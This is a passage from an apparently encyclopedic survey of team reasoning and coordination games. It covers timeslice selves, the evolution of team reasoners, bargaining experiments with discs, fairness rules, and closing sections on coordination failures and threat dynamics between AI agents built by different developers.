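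Gold and Colman reply that, strictly speaking, a person isn't a single agent. Economists who study decisions over time often model a person as a series of momentary selves, called timeslices, each of which chooses according to its own preferences. These selves can face the same problems as separate people. Suppose a student has five free evenings before an exam. An evening out is worth 3 to the self who enjoys it, but it worsens her exam result, which lowers the payoff of each of the five selves by 1. Each self gains 2 by going out, whatever the others do. But if they all go out, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2, whereas each would have had 0 if they had all stayed in. This is a prisoner's dilemma with five players, and Gold suggests that the selves can solve it by thinking of themselves as a team over time.

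Most people think Tuesday's self should study, because they judge her by the goals of the whole person. If the chooser's goals took priority merely because she was the one choosing, Tuesday's self should go out instead. People who think she should study therefore can't say that Ann's goals take priority over the pair's merely because Ann is the one choosing.

The comparison defeats that defence of the individual, but there are others. When Tuesday's self stays in, the person who gives up the evening also passes the exam. But when Ann cooperates and Bob defects, Bob gets the benefit and Ann gets nothing. John Rawls made the related complaint that utilitarianism neglects the separateness of persons. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where the pair can gain at Ann's expense, but not in Hi-Lo, where it can't.

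One could also accept the conclusion, which most people reject, that rationality belongs to the momentary self. The philosopher Derek Parfit held this view, although he thought morality may require the momentary self to do what is best for the whole person or for a group. Christine Korsgaard argued that people who pursue projects over time have reason to put the whole person first. But she relied on a Kantian idea of rationality, under which people's goals can be irrational, as well as the means they choose. Neither claims that instrumental rationality alone requires a momentary self to serve the whole person.

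### Moral reasons to identify

Hurley's proposal can also mean that we should judge the possible units by goals that belong to nobody in particular. The overall good, as utilitarians understand it, is such a goal, and Regan uses it to specify whom people should cooperate with. Gold and Colman object that this helps only those who have already adopted moral goals, and that nobody has satisfactorily explained why a rational agent must adopt them. They also cite Bardsley's remark that asking whether I should think as "I" or as "we" presupposes the point of view of an "I".

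They conclude that any argument that people ought to identify with a group must rely on more than instrumental rationality, and they think morality is the most promising basis for one. Two philosophers hoped to show that rationality itself requires something similar, but admit that they haven't. Elizabeth Anderson holds that morality requires us to identify with a community that includes all our narrower groups, but has no argument that rationality does. In 2013 Gauthier, who had earlier proposed the principle of coordination, argued that rational players should aim together for an outcome that is efficient and divides the gains fairly. He conceded that he had not yet connected this social morality to rational choice.

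A moral answer seems to abandon the original claim that Hi is the *rational* choice. Gold and Colman accept that such an answer would turn team reasoning into a theory of moral choice, which many of its supporters never intended. Morality also seems out of place in Hi-Lo, since two strangers who are playing for a few pounds and both choose Lo seem foolish rather than wicked. Moral goals would not be enough to help them anyway, because Hodgson's act-utilitarians cared only about the overall good and still could not decide what to do. A moral reason would have to support a way of deciding as well as a goal, as Regan's does.

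What remains of the original claim is that it is rational for Ann and Bob to choose Hi if they identify with the pair and know this about each other. This is still an advance on the standard theory, but it doesn't show that a player who sees the game only as a problem for herself is making a mistake.

### Would team reasoners survive?

Even if nobody can come to identify with a group by reasoning, people who tend to identify with groups might do better than people who don't. Amadae and Lempert (2015), in *The long-term viability of team reasoning*, model a population of team reasoners and individual reasoners who meet at random and play either Hi-Lo or a prisoner's dilemma once. Team reasoners always choose Hi in Hi-Lo and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Individual reasoners always defect, and because best-reply reasoning doesn't determine a choice in Hi-Lo, they choose Hi only with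 some fixed probability. The type that earns more on average becomes more common. Bacharach had thought that team reasoning might spread through competition between groups, but in this model it can spread without such competition.

In one of Amadae and Lempert's examples, each Hi-Lo payoff is 1 less than the one used above, but this doesn't affect which type earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Individual reasoners choose Hi half the time.

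A lone individual reasoner among team reasoners gains 1 relative to them in each prisoner's dilemma and loses 1 on average in each game of Hi-Lo, so she does worse than they do if more than half the games are Hi-Lo. A lone team reasoner among individual reasoners loses 1 relative to them in each prisoner's dilemma and gains only ¼ in each game of Hi-Lo, because the others so often fail to choose Hi. She does better than they do only if more than 80 per cent of the games are Hi-Lo. Between 50 and 80 per cent, the outcome depends on the initial proportions of the two types. At 60 per cent, team reasoners take over if they start with more than five-ninths of the population and die out if they start with less.

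These results depend heavily on how individual reasoners play Hi-Lo. If they choose Hi less than a third of the time, a few team reasoners can't spread among them, however common Hi-Lo is. If they always choose Hi, they coordinate as well as team reasoners and outcompete them as long as there are any prisoner's dilemmas at all, because they don't lose payoff by cooperating. This is a problem for the model, since almost everybody chooses Hi in experiments.

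Amadae and Lempert suggest that individual reasoners may do worse outside the laboratory, where they can mistake a Hi-Lo game for a prisoner's dilemma. They imagine someone who stays at home, planning to steal another person's catch from a hunt. The hunter fights back and both are badly injured, so the thief would also have done better if they had hunted together. A team reasoner would have gone hunting even if she had made the same mistake.

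Amadae and Lempert also consider a flexible reasoner, who reasons as a team member in Hi-Lo and as an individual in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone would reason this way if she followed Hurley's advice game by game and judged only by her own payoffs. She does better than a team reasoner unless switching between the two ways of reasoning lowers her payoff too much. They assume that switching lowers it by an average of *kx*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of games that are Hi-Lo, so the loss is largest when the two games are equally common. If cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff by 1, team reasoners do better only if *x* is above 1/*k*. If *k* is 2, more than half the games must be Hi-Lo, and if *k* is 1 or less, team reasoners never do better.

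Team reasoners can also protect themselves by taking account of how many other team reasoners there are. In another example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 3 and the defector gains 2. These team reasoners then cooperate only if they make up more than half the population. Below that share, they defect like everyone else but do better at Hi-Lo, so their numbers grow. Once they are a majority, they start cooperating and individual reasoners exploit them, so their numbers fall again and the population stays close to an even split.

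Amadae and Lempert conclude that evolution gives no reason to dismiss team reasoning as an explanation of how people behave. Their model supports this, at least where Hi-Lo games are common and individual reasoners are bad at them. But it doesn't follow that Ann has a reason to identify with Bob. Individual reasoners who mostly choose Lo can survive too, and nobody would take that as a reason to imitate them. Ann could also belong to the type that does better on average and still lose by cooperating with Bob today.

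The averages matter more to someone choosing a lasting habit, such as a parent deciding how to bring up a child. In the example where individual reasoners choose Hi half the time, suppose 90 per cent of the games are Hi-Lo. A parent who cared only about the child's own payoffs would then do better to raise a team reasoner than an individual reasoner. Raising a flexible reasoner would be better still, unless the burden on the child of learning to tell the two games apart outweighed the benefit.

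## When members rank the equilibria differently

In Hi-Lo, a player who asks what would be best for the pair gets a definite answer. Now suppose Ann and Bob want to meet at one of two pubs, the Xavier or the Yggdrasil. Ann likes the Xavier twice as much as the Yggdrasil, Bob has the opposite preference, and both like being together ten times as much as being apart. This version of the battle of the sexes comes from the essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*.

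| Pub game | Xavier | Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, and both equilibria are efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one friend without being worse for the other. The rule "Choose what is best for the group" still requires Ann and Bob to meet, but it doesn't determine where. The payoffs add up to 30 at either pub. No other calculation from the payoffs can favour one pub if it treats the friends alike, because swapping both the friends and the pubs leaves the payoff table unchanged. The mixed equilibrium treats them alike, but each friend goes to their own favourite about 70 per cent of the time, so they meet only 42 per cent of the time. Each gets about 7.3 on average, less than the 10 they would get by meeting at the other's favourite.

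Unselfishness doesn't help either. If each friend cared only about the other's payoff, Ann would favour the Yggdrasil and Bob the Xavier, and they would face the same game with their roles reversed. If both cared about their total payoff, they would no longer disagree but would have no reason to prefer either pub, as in the coin game.

A convention could settle the matter, though one friend would need more confidence in the other to follow it. If the convention is to meet at the Xavier, Ann should follow it as long as she is more than 30 per cent sure that Bob will, whereas Bob needs to be more than 70 per cent sure that Ann will. Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, makes the same point about the usual battle of the sexes, where the thresholds are one-third and two-thirds.

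### Three measures of the group's good

In less symmetrical games, a rule for measuring the group's good can break the tie, but the result may depend on the rule. Suppose Ann and Bob can meet at any of three restaurants, and each gets nothing if they go to different ones. Each of the last three columns shows the restaurants' scores under a different rule, with the winner in bold.

| Restaurant | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Mutual advantage |
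|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 30 | 3 | **33** | 90 | 30% |
| Indian | 21 | 10 | 31 | **210** | 70% |
| Thai | 24 | 8 | 32 | 192 | **80%** |

The sum treats a point of Ann's payoff as worth the same as a point of Bob's. Standard utility theory gives no basis for this, because multiplying all of one person's payoffs by the same positive number leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. If we triple Bob's payoffs, for example, the sums become 39, 51 and 48, and the Indian restaurant wins. The sum therefore makes sense only if the payoffs measure something comparable between people, such as money or well-being on a common scale. Maximizing the sum can also sacrifice one player to another. Radzvilas gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, but one player would get 5 by defecting against a cooperator. The largest sum then requires the other player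 to cooperate and get nothing.

The second rule, from John Nash's work on bargaining, ranks equilibria by the product of the players' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree, which here is zero. Tripling Bob's payoffs triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so we can apply the rule without comparing one person's payoffs with another's. An equilibrium that is worse for one player can still rank higher if the other's gain is proportionally large enough. Moving from the Thai restaurant to the Indian one reduces Ann's gain by an eighth and raises Bob's by a quarter, so the product rises. But even if we can compare people's payoffs, and know that the evening matters far more to Ann than to Bob, that knowledge doesn't affect the ranking.

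Radzvilas developed the third rule with Jurgis Karpus. It measures how far an outcome takes each player from a reference point towards that player's best outcome in the game, and scores the outcome by the lower of the two figures. With zero as the reference point, the Thai restaurant gives both friends 80 per cent of their best payoff, while the Indian one gives Bob 100 per cent but Ann only 70. This rule also gives the same answer if we triple Bob's payoffs. It does make one comparison between the players, since it counts moving Ann from her reference point to her best outcome as equal to doing the same for Bob.

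That comparison makes the third rule sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth restaurant opens, worth 5 to Ann and 20 to Bob. It scores only 17 per cent, but it doubles Bob's best payoff, so the Thai restaurant now gives him 40 per cent of his best and the Indian one 50. The rule switches from the Thai restaurant to the Indian, while the other two rules rank the original three as before. In some games, the outcome also depends on whether the reference point is a player's worst payoff or the most she can guarantee herself.

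### A coin that both can see

In the pub game, the friends could toss a coin that both can see and go to the Xavier if it lands heads and the Yggdrasil if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Bob would have preferred tails, but he expects Ann to go to the Xavier, so his best choice is to go there too. This is a correlated equilibrium in which the coin replaces Aumann's mediator. The friends always meet, and before the toss each has an expected payoff of 15, about twice what they get in the mixed equilibrium.

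But the coin doesn't determine where Ann and Bob should go until they agree to use it. Heads could just as well mean the Yggdrasil, and always going to the Xavier, whatever the coin shows, is also an equilibrium. If they see a coin land heads without having made an agreement, Bob should go to the Xavier only if he is more than 70 per cent sure that Ann will. They could equally well agree to use the weather, the date or the number of the next bus.

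They also have to agree on the odds. A coin that lands heads with probability *h* gives Ann 10 + 10*h* on average and Bob 20 − 10*h*, and following it is an equilibrium for every value of *h*. Even odds are the obvious choice between the pubs, but not between the restaurants. An even chance of the Greek or the Indian restaurant would give Ann 25.5 on average and Bob 6.5, so Ann would gain and Bob would lose compared with going to the Thai one.

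Radzvilas notes that some theorists regard conventions in general as correlated equilibria. Traffic lights fit this description well. One driver has to wait while the other goes, and both accept this because they have already learned what the colours mean.

### Bargaining without talk

Schelling thought focal points could also work when players disagree about which equilibrium is best, provided they have much more to gain from matching than from getting their own way. In his view, rational players can bring themselves to take the smaller payoff when the clue favours the other person.

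*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this with 118 students. Each saw two discs on an on-screen table and claimed the discs they wanted, without talking to the other player. If both players claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, each got the value of what they had claimed. In some games one disc lay closer to each player, which suggested an obvious division, and in others both discs were equally far from both players. The results table shows how often two participants paired at random would have made compatible claims.

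| Value of the two discs to each player | One disc closer to each | Both equally far |
|---|---|---|
| £10 and £10 | 80% | 48% |
| £10 and £11 | 58% | 47% |
| A much larger difference | 52% | 47% |

So a difference of £1 removed about two-thirds of the benefit of the clue. Greed can't be the whole explanation, because in the £10 and £11 games only 42 per cent of those who claimed a single disc claimed the more valuable one. Many participants seem to have left the more valuable disc to the other player. When both players do this, they claim the same disc, just as they do when both try to take the more valuable one.

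Isoni and colleagues had expected the clue to work better if the players didn't know whether their interests conflicted. But when each player knew only their own values for the discs, success with the clue fell to 52 and 51 per cent. Most participants claimed the disc that was worth more to them, although this couldn't help them coordinate. When neither player knew any of the values, success rose to 64 and 62 per cent, still well below 80. The researchers suggest that the mere possibility of conflict may make people less inclined to think as "we", or that the extra complexity confused them.

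Unequal payoffs and conflicting interests usually occur together, so either could have caused the difficulty in coordinating. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated them in *The pizza night game*, in which a couple have to meet at one of two pizzerias. The wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does, so their payoffs are unequal wherever they meet, but neither prefers one pizzeria to the other. Inequality didn't stop participants in games like this from using a clue to coordinate. The main obstacle to coordination was conflict of interest. People seem to accept a smaller share when they can't avoid it, but find it harder to coordinate when they have to settle who gets the larger one.

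*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports another experiment, with 100 participants, in which two players who claimed the same disc lost only that disc. Claiming every disc could therefore never lower a player's own payoff, and level-k theory predicts that anyone who reasons at least one step ahead will do so. Yet in 20 of the 24 games, at most half of the participants did. Most of the others claimed one side of the most equal division that left no disc unclaimed, as team reasoning predicts. But consideration for the other player would also lead people to leave some discs, and in every game at least 35 per cent of participants claimed them all.

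An equal division can also serve as a clue, as in the experiments described earlier. In one of Faillo and colleagues' games, described by Isoni and colleagues, 69 per cent of players chose an option that paid 9 to each, although each of the other two options paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other. When the first option paid 9 to one player and 8 to the other, only 5.6 per cent chose it.

### Fairness as a way of choosing

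The economist Ken Binmore gives fairness this role in society as a whole. In his view, morality evolved as a way of choosing among the equilibria of what he calls the Game of Life. His argument relies on repeated games, which *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* (Skyrms 2022) traces to a 1950 experiment at the RAND Corporation. Two people played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and both cooperated in 60 rounds. John Nash objected to treating the rounds as separate games. In a single long game, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again.

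If players care enough about the future, such threats can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives everyone more than they could secure alone. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 to each player and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Ann could cooperate in only two-thirds of the rounds and threaten to stop cooperating unless Bob cooperated in every round. She would average 2⅓ and he would average 1⅓, which is better for him than permanent defection. The essay that introduced the pub game concludes from such cases that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems". People can often enforce a solution they have agreed on, but they may disagree about which one to choose.

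Binmore proposes that people choose among these equilibria by imagining themselves behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the pub game, either pub is then worth 15 on average, so the veil gives them a reason to meet but not to choose one pub over the other. Among the restaurants, someone who wanted the highest average would choose the Greek one, while someone who cared most about the worse-off person would choose the Indian. Both choices depend on comparing Ann's payoffs with Bob's. If we triple Bob's, the Indian restaurant has the highest average and the Thai is best for the worse-off person. Binmore thinks that people may have evolved the ability to make such comparisons, which would help only if they all made them in roughly the same way.

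Skyrms also points out that the original folk theorems assume there is no known last round, but human lives and societies are finite. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, fully rational players will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can survive if players can't carry out such long calculations, if they settle for strategies that are nearly best, or if they are unsure how rational the others are. Skyrms thinks limited calculation fits Binmore's theory fairly well. If cooperation depends instead on uncertainty about others' rationality, choosing a moral rule would mean choosing what people should believe about each other, which he compares to picking an ideology.

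Binmore's account explains why a society benefits from a shared standard of fairness. But a society with a different standard could coordinate just as well, and two people brought up with different standards might fail to coordinate.

### Choosing the rule is another coordination problem

Suppose Ann and Bob both decide to do what is best for the pair, but Ann measures this by the sum and Bob by the product. She goes to the Greek restaurant, he goes to the Indian one, and they get nothing. Each of them also has a selfish reason to favour their own rule. If they can choose between only these two rules, they face this game:

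| | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 30, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Product** | 0, 0 | 21, 10 |

This is another battle of the sexes. They could look for a principle to choose between the rules, but they might disagree about that too. Virtual bargaining, in which each works out what they would have agreed on, has the same problem, because they must both imagine the same bargain. Goyal and Janssen similarly concluded that learning can create new conventions only if the players already share some.

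The regress does no harm in Hi-Lo, where all three rules select (Hi, Hi). Players also don't always need exactly the same rule. The pub essay recommends that people not accept just any improvement, but also not break off all cooperation over a slightly unfair deal. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing £100. Ann thinks her fair share is £60, and Bob thinks £50 each is fair. They could agree that neither will get more than the other considers fair, so Ann gets £50, Bob gets £40 and £10 goes to waste. If Ann had thought £55 was fair for her, they would have wasted only £5. They still have to agree to use this method.

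Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* applies the regress to AI agents built by different developers, treating each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game. Even if the developers agree on how to measure the common good, several combinations of agents may do equally well, and agents from different combinations may clash. The developers may also disagree about fairness. In a repeated, asymmetric version of Chicken, one developer might train its agents to take turns, which gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Another might train its agents to equalise the payoffs, which requires twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. Each developer's agents could cooperate perfectly among themselves and still do disastrously against the other's.

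Clifton adds that agents can clash because they start with different beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens to do 100 points of damage unless another hands over 20. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has really committed itself, and should give in only if it thinks this is more than 20 per cent likely. If the threatener believes that the target puts the chance at 30 per cent, it will commit itself and make the threat. If the target actually puts the chance at 10 per cent, the target will refuse and the threatener will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had agreed on the probability beforehand, the threatener would have made the threat only when the target was going to give in, so there could still be extortion but no damage.

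DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why more capable agents may still clash in this way, even if they can read each other's programs and make commitments that depend on what they find. If Bob's program adjusts its demands to fit Ann's, Ann has an incentive to write a program that demands more from anyone who adjusts. In the pub game, if Bob is known to go wherever Ann goes, he will end up at the Xavier with 10. If he commits to the Yggdrasil without looking at her plan, he gets 20 if she gives way and 2 if she has committed to the Xavier. The risk is worth taking if he thinks the probability that she will give way is above four-ninths. If she thinks the same about him, both will insist and get 2 each.

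DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that such failures are inevitable, or that it is rational to risk them. He argues that researchers should ask what capable agents are likely to believe about each other rather than assume they will reach an equilibrium, because an agent may do better by not finding out what the other will do. He doubts that agents will avoid the problem by reasoning alike, since two agents with the same decision theory can still model a situation differently or notice different evidence. But he sees promise in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, whatever the outcome would otherwise have been. It is difficult to make failure less harmful without making the agents more stubborn. If missing each other at the pubs were worth 8 to each friend instead of 2, Bob would have reason to insist even if he thought the chance of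 Ann giving way was only slightly more than one-sixth.

The surest remedy Clifton considers is for the developers to build a single agent together, or to agree on the full design of all their agents. If that is too much to expect, they could agree on procedures for the most dangerous encounters. These would specify how the agents should measure fairness, punish departures from the fair outcome and form beliefs from evidence they can all see. Averaging the beliefs that the agents report wouldn't be enough, because the target of a threat would gain by pretending to doubt the threat.

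Agreeing on procedures beforehand doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since developers who can foresee which procedure will favour them will bargain over the procedure instead. But they can talk to each other before their agents have committed to anything. Agreement should also be easier if nobody yet knows who will benefit, just as Ann and Bob can more easily agree to abide by a coin toss before the coin lands than after.
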